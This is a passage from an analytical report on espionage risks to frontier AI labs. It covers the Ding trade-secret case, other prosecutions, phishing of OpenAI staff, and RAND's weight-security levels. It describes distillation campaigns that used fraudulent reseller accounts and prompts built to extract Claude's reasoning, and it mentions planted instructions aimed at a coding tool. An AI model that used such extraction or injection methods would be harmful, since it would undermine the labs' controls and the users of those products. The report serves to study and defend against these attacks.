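His lawyers asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss the case, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused, ruling that the statute has no such requirement, Courthouse News reported. But he voiced doubts about the prosecution early on, saying at a hearing in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

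The prosecution therefore did not need to show that a handler in Beijing had directed Ding. It relied on what he had written and on the investors and customers he had sought. His slides for investors quoted Chinese government policies on AI. In his talent-programme application, he promised to help China. A Zhisuan memo of 14 December 2023 discussed selling to government agencies and universities, and his list of prospective customers included Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer company, and an industry ministry think tank. He had also told the head of MiraclePlus that Lingang Group, a state-owned enterprise in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan if MiraclePlus took part.

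At the 11-day trial, the defence said that Ding had made personal notes to help him remember his work. Prosecutors had no evidence that he had sent the documents to anyone, or opened them after uploading them to his Google Drive. His lawyer Lora Krsulich told the jurors that a person can be a bad employee without being a criminal. Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. There is a little support for this in the recruiter's messages, where he passed on one company's concern that Google's infrastructure was so specific to Google that its engineers might not adapt elsewhere. The jury deliberated for about three hours and found Ding guilty on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026.

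In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the FBI called Ding's conviction the first for AI-related economic espionage, and one of its senior officials said he had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". FDD, a Washington think tank, repeated the phrase almost exactly in *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026). Even the strongest evidence showed only that Ding was an entrepreneur who hoped the government would become a customer, whereas the phrase suggests he was working for it.

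### The problem with the dates

Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June 2026 and refused a new trial, according to *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), from the legal news service MLex. He also rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury, Law360 reported. But on the espionage counts, he repeatedly raised the timing of the evidence. The charged thefts ran from May 2022 to April 2023, while nearly all the evidence connecting Ding to the Chinese state came from the last four months of 2023. At one hearing, Chhabria said it was very hard to conclude what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October.

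Prosecutors argued that Ding could have had the whole plan, including the state partners, from the first upload. They added that in December 2023, when he was certainly pursuing state customers, he had downloaded the documents from his Google Drive account to his own computer. Chhabria replied that they had never told the jury this download was a theft. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, agreed and said prosecutors could have fixed the problem with a few sentences at trial.

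On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his reasons. He saw no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give it trade secrets. He wrote that the later evidence merely suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

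The acquittal rested partly on a technical gap in the dates, which prosecutors would have closed if they had presented the December download to the jury as a theft. They would still have had to persuade the judge that hoping to sell a computing platform to a state-owned company amounts to intending that the theft benefit the state, though a higher court could take a broader view of that than he did. Neither side produced any sign that Chinese intelligence had recruited or directed Ding, or had ever received his files.

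### The sentence and the appeals

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports differ on the size of his fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500, while Business Today (2026) gives it as $25,000. The headline of a March article, *Ex-Google Software Engineer Sentenced For 'Economic Espionage' On Sharing AI Trade Secrets* (Suresh, 2026), described Ding as already sentenced, but the article reported only his conviction.

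The sentence was well below the ten-year maximum for each theft count but well above the zero to six months that the guidelines recommended. Chhabria thought that range did not reflect the seriousness of the crime, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge describing a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Federal guidelines for theft depend heavily on financial loss, so a range that starts at zero suggests that prosecutors could not establish much measurable loss to Google. The range is a poor guide to what the documents would have been worth to a well-funded Chinese company, had one received them.

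Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*), and the Justice Department is appealing to reinstate the espionage counts (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

On 19 October, before the appeals were decided, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. According to UDN's *美制裁中國籍前Google工程師相關公司 北京促撤回措施* (in Chinese), the department cited the seven theft counts and said the theft was meant to benefit Ding himself and Chinese technology companies. That description is more careful than the FBI's in January. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI progress has nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

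### Other prosecutions

Trade-secret cases with a connection to AI began with self-driving cars. Federal prosecutors in California have charged three former Apple engineers with taking files from the company's car project. In each case, the alleged destination was a Chinese company, but the prosecutors did not charge any of the three with economic espionage. They also prosecuted Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who left Google's self-driving programme for Uber, in a case with no connection to China. The judge who sentenced him called it the biggest trade-secret crime he had ever seen, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

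In an industrial chemistry case, a jury convicted Walter Liew, a California businessman, of economic espionage in 2014 for selling DuPont's trade secrets to Chinese state-owned companies. The appeal court upheld the main convictions in 2017. Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage* (2017) describes the verdict as the first of its kind from a federal jury. The Ding trial involved no comparable sales to state companies. Yet even in the DuPont case, prosecutors never convicted the main state-owned buyer, the Pangang Group. They dropped the charges for good in July 2026, after 15 years, as Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports.

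| Defendant | Company that owned the secrets | Material | Alleged beneficiary | Charge | Outcome | China, state or frontier lab? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | Google (employer) | AI chip and data-centre designs | His start-up; also, prosecutors said, the Chinese state | Trade-secret theft; economic espionage | Guilty of theft, acquitted of espionage; both sides appealing | China; state link unproven; Google owns a frontier lab |
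| Xiaolang Zhang | Apple (employer) | Circuit design for a self-driving car | Chinese carmaker Xpeng | Trade-secret theft | Pleaded guilty in 2022; 120 days in prison | China only |
| Jizhong Chen | Apple (employer) | Self-driving car files and photographs | A Chinese self-driving company | Trade-secret theft | Charged in 2019 | China only |
| Weibao Wang | Apple (employer) | Self-driving source code | A Chinese company's American subsidiary | Trade-secret theft | Charged in 2023, after he had left for China | China only |
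| Anthony Levandowski | Google (employer) | Self-driving car files | Himself and Uber | Trade-secret theft | Pleaded guilty; 18 months in prison; presidential pardon in 2021 | None |
| Walter Liew | DuPont (not his employer) | Methods for making white pigment | Chinese state-owned companies | Economic espionage; trade-secret theft | Convicted in 2014; main convictions upheld in 2017 | China and a state |
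| Abdulrahman Alfozan | OpenAI (employer) | Executives' conversations | None alleged | Intercepting oral communications | In custody in mid-October 2026, awaiting trial | Frontier lab only |

The last row is the newest case and the only one in which the target was a standalone frontier lab. Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, joined OpenAI in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, staff found an encrypted audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors think someone had put it there about two days earlier. According to ANI's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*, cameras recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, and someone using an account linked to his wife had asked a chatbot how to build a continuous recorder. On 5 October, cameras showed him checking the area around the television, and later that day security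 staff found a second recorder in a bag he had left unattended. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

FBI Director Kash Patel placed the OpenAI engineer's arrest among the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities, and the Director of National Intelligence connected it to the global race for superintelligence. The charge is much narrower. It carries up to five years in prison and doesn't involve a foreign power. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* notes that authorities have not established that the Saudi government took part or that any recording reached a foreign government. OpenAI has no indication that the engineer improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data, according to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*. He is presumed innocent, and he may have had a private motive or none that a court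 will accept as criminal.

If the allegations are true, they show both a weakness and a strength in OpenAI's defences. Someone without permission to use the room got in more than once and left a recorder there. But OpenAI's own staff found the recorder within days, whereas Google had needed 19 months and an outside tip.

### The Strike Force and the China Initiative

The number of prosecutions depends partly on how many people the government assigns to them. In 2023 the Justice and Commerce Departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to keep sensitive technology away from hostile governments, and the case against Wang was among the first it announced. The force had brought 25 cases by the end of 2024, but many concerned illegal exports, often to Russia or Iran, rather than AI theft. The Trump administration has since reportedly disbanded it. If charges become rarer over the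 next few years, the loss of a specialised team could be the reason as easily as a fall in theft.

The Strike Force followed the more controversial China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in 2018 to pursue economic espionage and trade-secret theft. The Initiative's best-known defendants, however, were academics accused of hiding their ties to Chinese institutions. Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, stood trial for fraud because he had not told NASA about contracts with a Chinese university. A judge acquitted him in September 2021, finding the evidence of bad intent unconvincing. Thomas (2021), in *Judge Acquits Nanotechnologist as Pressure Mounts on DOJ China Initiative*, wrote that the ruling echoed broader criticism that the programme's cases were ill-founded. Four months after the acquittal, prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang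 Chen, an engineering professor at MIT.

Critics complained that investigators started from people's ethnicity and then looked for a crime. According to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*, Hu's lawyer, Phil Lomonaco, said that the FBI had orders to find Chinese economic espionage and "concocted a crime where one did not exist". The Biden administration ended the initiative in 2022 and said that it would pursue Chinese economic espionage in other ways. The Wire China describes the prosecutions of academics as mostly failures. But the failed case against Hu, a professor, was over a grant form. Prosecutors had not accused him of stealing anything, so the case is weak evidence about theft from companies.

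In Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI's HR department called his warning about Chinese espionage racist. A manager who remembered the Hu and Chen cases had a reason to be nervous about such warnings that had nothing to do with sympathy for Beijing or scientific dialogue, but it would have been a poor reason to ignore a specific warning about security. Ding was convicted of theft, and that kind of caution can let such thefts go unnoticed. Suspicion can also harm innocent people, as it did Hu, who was acquitted. Both men were born in China, so an employer could not have identified Ding as the risk by his nationality, but could have done so from his upload history.

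### Who gets caught

Ding was discovered because he promoted himself on a stage in Beijing. A trained agent would not have done that, had an intern swipe his badge, or put a vice-president's name on a false reference. Before a theft can become a court case, the company has to notice it and tell the FBI, and prosecutors have to find a suspect they can arrest and evidence they can show in public. Wang was already in China when prosecutors announced the charges against him. The people in the table are therefore likely to be clumsier, and more often motivated by commercial gain, than the thieves who have never appeared in court. The absence of convicted Chinese agents at the labs is about what one would expect whether the labs had no such agents or a few skilled ones.

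If the FBI looks hardest at engineers with Chinese connections, prosecutions will also exaggerate China's share of thefts. Levandowski was prosecuted for taking self-driving files to an American competitor, but other employers may have handled similar thefts with a lawsuit or a quiet dismissal. Court records also rarely include approaches to lab staff that weren't prosecuted. These cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often people steal AI secrets, for China or for anyone else.

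The cases do show that there is a market for stolen AI trade secrets. Chinese investors were willing to fund a man who offered to copy Google's computing platform, and a Chinese district government was running a programme that might have rewarded him for bringing it to China. An engineer could see that he stood to gain from such a theft without any instruction from a spy. This sort of theft is a real danger to the labs, but it differs from a state operation to take a model's weights. Good defences against insiders would do much to stop this sort of theft.

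This record contains almost no evidence for the accusation against the safety community. Ding worked on Google's data-centre infrastructure, not in a safety team, and critics who talk about safety-focused labs do not usually mean Google. Google owns Google DeepMind, which employs safety researchers, but nothing in the trial evidence connects them with the security of TPU documents. Ding had finished copying by the end of 2023, months before Aschenbrenner published his essay. Corporate security staff failed to stop him because of a weak filter and an investigation that ended too soon.

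One indirect connection is that Google rents TPUs to Anthropic, and MiraclePlus advertised Ding as a builder of a platform that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI used. The advertisement may have been exaggerated, but labs do depend on suppliers. Even if a lab vets its own researchers and secures its weights, an engineer at the company that supplies its chips can still copy the designs of the machines that trained those weights.

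## What incident reports and company disclosures show

The two best-documented attempts by outside hackers to steal a frontier lab's secrets both targeted OpenAI. In 2023 a hacker got into the company's internal discussion forum, but OpenAI did not believe a foreign government was behind it. In 2024 a suspected Chinese group sent malicious emails to OpenAI staff, but the company said the attempt failed.

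### Two attacks on OpenAI

The New York Times revealed the forum intrusion in July 2024, more than a year after it happened. Its sources were two people familiar with the incident, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*. OpenAI employees used the forum to discuss the company's latest technologies. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the hacker took details of how OpenAI's systems were designed, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. The hacker may therefore have obtained algorithmic secrets, but not weights.

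Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner information. They did not tell the police or the FBI, because they thought the hacker had no link to a foreign government.

OpenAI may well have been right about that, and the incident does not support the claim about China. But it can be hard to tell whom a hacker works for, and the FBI never got the chance to compare this intrusion with others it knew about. The incident does show that an outsider could get into a place where a frontier lab's staff discussed unpublished technology, which was Aschenbrenner's main worry. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) reports that the incident led Aschenbrenner to send his memo to the board. OpenAI told the Times that it had not dismissed him over the memo and disagreed with his "characterizations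 of our security".

The phishing campaign has a clearer link to China. In May 2024 a source OpenAI considered credible warned the company that a group known as SweetSpecter was emailing some of its employees at their work and personal addresses. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem and attached a file called "some problems.zip". Anyone who opened the file inside would have seen a list of error messages while, in the background, the file installed a program that let the hackers run commands, take screenshots and copy data.

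OpenAI says in *SweetSpecter* (2024) that its existing security controls stopped the emails before they reached anyone's work inbox. It calls the whole campaign a failed attempt, though its filters could not have stopped messages to personal accounts. The SweetSpecter group had previously gone after political targets in the Middle East, Africa and Asia, and OpenAI believed this was the first time anyone had publicly identified an American AI company among its targets. OpenAI was fairly cautious about attribution, describing the group as a "suspected China-based adversary" without identifying it as part of the Chinese state.

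### Approaches to staff

In late 2026 three American and British newspapers reported that foreign spies were taking an interest in lab employees. The Wall Street Journal's article, which Mint carried in October, opens with a scenario from OpenAI's staff training in which a stranger befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and turns out to be a spy. In another training story, a foreign service sends three people in turn to an American diplomat's hotel room in Russia to seduce him. Anthropic and Google have given their employees similar warnings. These warnings show what the labs fear, but the article documents no actual approach by a foreign spy to a lab employee. The real cases it cites, including those of Linwei Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan, all come from the courts.

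In December, The New York Times reported a suspected spy's approach to an engineer in Google's AI division. The engineer said that a woman had started talking to him at a New York gym earlier in the year and claimed to come from a small Californian town near where he grew up. She also said she shared his interest in climbing, according to the Italian news site Key4biz. When he met her again the next day near his hotel, he thought there were too many coincidences and reported her to Google's security team, who later told him she was most likely a spy. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) reports that a second person confirmed his account. The engineer's story does not link the woman to any country, and there is no sign that she learned anything useful.

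A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected "honey traps", where an agent uses sex or romance to get close to a target, had nearly doubled in a year. Many of them involved staff in the AI division. Without a starting number, we can't tell whether that means a rise from three cases to six or from 100 to 200. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave their staff new advice about strangers in 2026, so some of the increase may come from employees reporting encounters they would once have ignored. The Times named Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as threats alongside China.

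The Financial Times wrote mostly about the companies' new defences. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) presents the newspaper's findings alongside a disclosure from Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing. Anthropic told investors that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. This is firmer evidence than an anonymous quotation, because a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. However, the statement does not mention China. North Koreans have used false identities to get remote jobs at many American companies, often just for the wages, and some of Anthropic's applicants could have been doing the same.

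The Times also reported on a relationship between Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Alice Huang, an executive at the company Megaspeed. American officials believe she is a Chinese intelligence asset. Jensen Huang told House committee leaders in writing that he did not believe she was a spy, and China's Foreign Ministry called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated". The allegation remains unproven and concerns a chip supplier rather than a frontier lab.

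### No confirmed theft of weights

No company, court or government has publicly confirmed that China has stolen a frontier model's weights. Alper reported for Reuters in the autumn of 2026 that there are few known cases of malicious actors stealing any model's weights (*Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*).

Reuters reported that Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress and is the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, had written to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their model weights, and for a description of their defences. None of the companies immediately responded to Reuters. Congress probably had no complete list of such attempts, since Khanna had to ask. Gladstone's informants may still be right that state hackers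 regularly stole leading models, but more than a year after Gladstone published that claim, nobody has publicly backed it with a named lab or a date.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude, its AI model, to help them break into other organisations. This differs from an attack on Anthropic itself, because the hackers did not need to steal Claude to use it. SweetSpecter did something similar on a smaller scale when it asked ChatGPT about software vulnerabilities while trying to phish OpenAI employees.

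### Sixteen million exchanges

Accusations of distillation are far more detailed than anything public about stolen weights. In the fullest company account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is roughly 700 exchanges per account, few enough for many of the accounts to pass as busy customers. The campaigns were detectable because coordinated accounts sent large numbers of very similar prompts aimed at the same narrow skill. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a completed answer, which yields good material for training another model to reason.

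Anthropic said it had high confidence about who was responsible. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still active. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

This would be strong evidence if outsiders could examine it, but Anthropic published totals and descriptions, not its logs. Anthropic also stands to gain from the accusation, since it competes with these companies and used the same post to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. OpenAI, also a competitor, made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a letter to the House committee on China. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing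 their data* quotes the letter.

The American government then took up the accusation. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that distillation let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming six companies. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes the agencies' allegations against each. The last column of the table below gives Anthropic's own count from February.

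| Company | What the agencies alleged | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025, for its Kimi models | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Extraction of reasoning and reinforcement-learning data, and attempts to manipulate Anthropic's coding tool with planted instructions | Over 13 million |
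| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, for its Qwen models | Not accused in February |
| StepFun | Extraction of reasoning and coding skills in late 2025 and early 2026 | Not accused in February |
| Z.AI | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 | Not accused in February |

DeepSeek is the most famous of the six, but it accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic counted.

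The agencies were much more cautious about the Chinese state, writing that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not mean the government ordered them. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the accusation was that Beijing tacitly encourages the practice but does not direct it.

None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. Lawfare, an American outlet covering national-security law, reported that the embassy had dismissed the White House's accusations in the spring as "pure slander". Neither statement addressed the specific claims about accounts and traffic. Computer Weekly and CyberScoop both point out that artists, authors and publishers accuse the American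 labs of training on their work without permission. These accusations make the labs' indignation harder to sympathise with, but they have no bearing on whether the Chinese companies did what the agencies allege.

Even if the accusations are entirely true, the distillers used Claude through accounts rather than breaking into Anthropic's systems. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the Chinese companies bought access from resellers, who ran networks of fraudulent accounts and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at a time, and when Anthropic banned one, another replaced it. Lawfare describes a supply chain of people who provide foreign phone numbers, payment services and forged identity documents. If a forgery doesn't work, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to pass the identity check in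 person.

The campaigns show that the labs struggled to control who used their products, not that their weights were exposed. Some of that difficulty comes with selling to millions of strangers, and stricter checks would also drive away honest customers. The agencies suggested that labs could secretly give suspected distillers slightly altered answers, but The Next Web points out that a lab that suspected the wrong person would be selling worse answers to a customer who had no way of knowing.

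The effort that companies put into distillation is weak evidence that they had not stolen the weights. A company with its own copy of Claude could generate as many answers as its chips allowed, without paying resellers or worrying about bans. MiniMax rushed to query the new model, which suggests that it had no copy of it. But a Chinese intelligence agency could hold stolen weights without sharing them with commercial companies, or a company could have a stolen copy of an older model and want the newest one.

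### Aschenbrenner's deadline

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner forecast that the labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and no one has publicly confirmed that a Chinese company or agency obtained an important unpublished training method from a frontier lab during those two years.

The known incidents do not supply the missing evidence. The forum hacker broke in before the forecast, and OpenAI saw no connection with a foreign state. Linwei Ding had copied his files by May 2023, and they described Google's computing infrastructure. SweetSpecter sent its emails a month before Aschenbrenner published, and OpenAI said it had blocked them. Jacob Coxon said he was 90% sure that there were Chinese spies inside OpenAI and Anthropic, but this was an insider's belief, and he did not name anything they had taken.

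Distillation comes closest to what Aschenbrenner predicted, since much of it happened within the two years and some of it targeted reasoning that the labs had tried to hide. The agencies' advisory is good evidence that Chinese companies had extracted a great deal of value from American models by mid-2026, but Aschenbrenner was writing about methods. A model's written reasoning can help a competitor train a similar model and may hint at how the original was trained, but it does not set out the training method.

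The forecast is therefore unconfirmed, but it could still be correct, because a successful theft of methods might leave no public trace for years. Aschenbrenner made his prediction confidently and gave a date, but nobody has yet published the evidence needed to claim that it came true.

### What a narrow gap can tell us

One might test the forecast by looking at how good Chinese models are. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) refers to the "near-frontier performance" of Chinese models whose weights are free to download. If American labs are spending vastly more and still cannot pull far ahead, one possible explanation is that their secrets are leaking.

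A small gap has several possible explanations besides theft. DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model. A stolen method could explain the speed. So could independent work by skilled researchers, who knew what to aim for once OpenAI had shown that such a model was possible, and who could draw on published research. A lab can also hire people who have worked on similar problems elsewhere. According to CyberScoop, the American agencies say that DeepSeek used the outputs of American models as training data for R1. The release date is consistent with all of these routes, and DeepSeek could have used several at once.

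A small gap is weak evidence of theft because it is likely whether or not anyone stole anything. Suppose, using invented figures, that Chinese labs would have a 90% chance of staying close behind if they had stolen key methods, and a 70% chance if they hadn't. Observing a small gap would then multiply the odds of theft by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, so someone who initially thought theft 50% likely should raise that estimate only to about 56%.

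A large gap between American and Chinese models would not rule out spying, because a thief needs chips to use a stolen method. The security official in Gladstone's anecdote thought that such a gap did rule it out. According to Lawfare, there is evidence that American export restrictions are already holding back Chinese models and have significantly delayed DeepSeek's V4.

Distillation also makes the gap harder to measure. A model trained on another's answers may do well on the tasks its makers chose to copy and less well on the rest, which could be one reason Kratsios referred to models that "appear" to match American ones. Nobody has published a good measure of how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. The agencies call it "the core, not merely a supplement" of the six companies' strategy, the House committee attributes "much of" the apparent progress to it, and Anthropic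 says the progress depends on it "in significant part". The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek seem too few to account for that much progress on their own, though DeepSeek allegedly queried several other companies' models too.

To distinguish theft from the alternatives, an investigator would need more specific evidence than a model's general ability. For example, a Chinese lab might use an unpublished technique with the same arbitrary settings an American lab had chosen, or release weights that matched those of a private model. MiniMax's change of target within 24 hours is modest evidence of this kind, because it ties the company's behaviour to one event at Anthropic. But it is evidence of distillation, and no one has made public anything as specific about stolen methods.

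### Who reports an incident

The public record depends on what companies and governments choose to disclose. OpenAI did not publicly disclose the forum intrusion because the hacker had not taken customers' or partners' data. By that reasoning, a lab could also stay silent about the theft of its most valuable training methods. Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official who worked on AI policy, said in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) that even organisations which take the problem seriously "are still being successfully hacked and exploited", but he named none of them. Governments also withhold evidence, and the House committee's report on Chinese models has a classified annex. Outsiders cannot tell whether such material contains proof of theft or only the sources for claims already made in public.

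Other people have reasons to make the problem sound as bad as possible. In the Wall Street Journal's article, Randy Watt said, "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there." He runs a firm that sells security and threat assessments, and he gave no basis for the number. Aviv Nahum, who questioned whether AI companies could manage the risk from insiders, heads a start-up that sells software for detecting it. Phil Venables, who explained why the labs had become bigger targets, is an investor in companies including Nahum's. They may all be right, and people who work in security learn things that others don't, but they are not three independent witnesses.

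Retellings can also overstate what has been proven. The same article states that Ding gave Google's material to China, but prosecutors never proved that he did.

The labs don't publish counts of suspicious contacts or of foreign attempts to obtain their technology, and even official counts of the two can move in opposite directions. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which collects reports from American defence contractors and universities with security clearances, identified about 2,900 foreign attempts to obtain sensitive information or technology in the 2025 fiscal year, up from about 2,700 in its previous report. Over the same period, the number of suspicious contacts those organisations reported fell from about 32,000 to 22,000. Someone who saw only the second figure would think spying had declined by almost a third.

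## Expert assessments of how well the labs are defended

Too few incidents have become public to tell how well the labs are defended, so the debate relies heavily on expert opinion. Most of the experts use the five security levels from RAND's 2024 study on securing model weights, but RAND did not grade any lab.

### How RAND built its scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four independent AI experts who had previously worked at such companies. The rest were six government national-security specialists, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. More than half had inside knowledge of the labs, but many of them worked for companies that would have to pay for whatever the study recommended.

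The researchers listed 38 ways to get at model weights and sorted them into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking the access controls and bypassing them. The other five are attacks specific to AI, access to isolated networks, physical entry, compromised suppliers, and human intelligence such as bribery or planted job candidates. Most of the 38 have already worked against real organisations.

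The experts then scored each route from 1 to 5 for each of five classes of attacker, based on how likely a single operation was to succeed. Eight routes scored 1 for amateurs, professional hackers and crime syndicates but higher for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals could miss all eight.

RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with only basic protection, so the scores do not describe the labs' actual defences. Most experts commented on a minority of the attack routes, and each score is a rough centre of opinion rather than an average. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but agreed less about what states can do. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. RAND's description of SL5 is therefore an informed guess about what would be enough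 to stop such an operation, and nobody can check it against a working example.

### What RAND recommended

RAND advises companies to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people direct access, and have everyone else reach the weights through narrow interfaces. It also advises them to run a programme to detect insider threats and to pay skilled outsiders to attack their systems ("red-teaming"). Any single defence can fail, so SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Lahav and Nevo count 167 recommended measures.

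The experts argued most about measures that would slow down work. Some said the weights could not be secure unless only a few dozen people had access, while others said cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Supporters thought this would prevent theft with little inconvenience, and opponents thought it would fail and interfere with legitimate use.

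Experts agreed much more about confidential computing, in which hardware protects a model's weights even while a chip is using them. In mid-2024 RAND considered it feasible in the near term, though not yet ready for everyday use.

SL5 would take much longer. Except when using the weights to serve customers, the company would have to keep them on a network with no outside connection, protected as well as top-secret intelligence. It would need to write its own software or get it from an exceptionally reliable supplier, and put security ahead of keeping its service running. It would also need specialised tamper-resistant devices that nobody had developed. RAND thought companies would probably need help from national-security agencies.

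RAND lists American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that attackers have breached despite heavy spending on security. Nearly every private company would fail SL5, but failing SL2 would be much harder to excuse, because its measures are standard good practice and the experts largely agreed on what it requires.

### What has changed since 2024

About a year after the study, Lahav and Nevo said the industry had not sufficiently addressed many of the warnings in it. They mentioned a critical flaw in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building on its AI models, that let attackers run code on the server holding the weights. Meta was already giving away its Llama weights, so the flaw is better evidence of weak AI software in general than of a danger to Meta's secrets.

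In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo then called for a national effort to reach the top level. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) set out a broader agenda, based on a workshop and interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere. The participants ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as most important, followed by better sharing of information about threats and incidents. Confidential computing came fourth and a tamper-resistant module for weights eighth. RAND had asked for both in 2024, and their presence on the 2026 list suggests that the labs still lacked satisfactory versions.

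The top priority is a job for the government, since a lab can't threaten China with sanctions or retaliation. Gekker and colleagues also say that a company can't handle attacks by states on its own. On this view, some of the weakness would remain even if every lab executive cared deeply about security.

Three of the paper's twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to frontier labs and governments. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit if labs and governments follow the paper's recommendations, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. One of the three, Dan Lahav, also co-wrote the 2024 study, when the company was called Pattern Labs.

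### The SL5 Task Force

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit project that began in March 2025 to work out how AI labs could reach SL5, the top security level. It is led by Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner. Reiner is the chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology, the American think tank that hosts the project. Two months after the project began, Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a group of about 40 people who wanted American labs to have the option of SL5 within three years.

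*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, says the aim is for a lab to be able to activate Security Level 5 (SL5) within three to six months of choosing to do so, not for labs to adopt it immediately. The institute also warns that, on the current path, AI research will probably be automated before SL5 is ready.

By March 2026 the project's technical side alone had 100 people, including security engineers from frontier labs, and the target was 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published that month, is a first draft of a technical standard. It focuses on things that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings, new chips and staff vetting.

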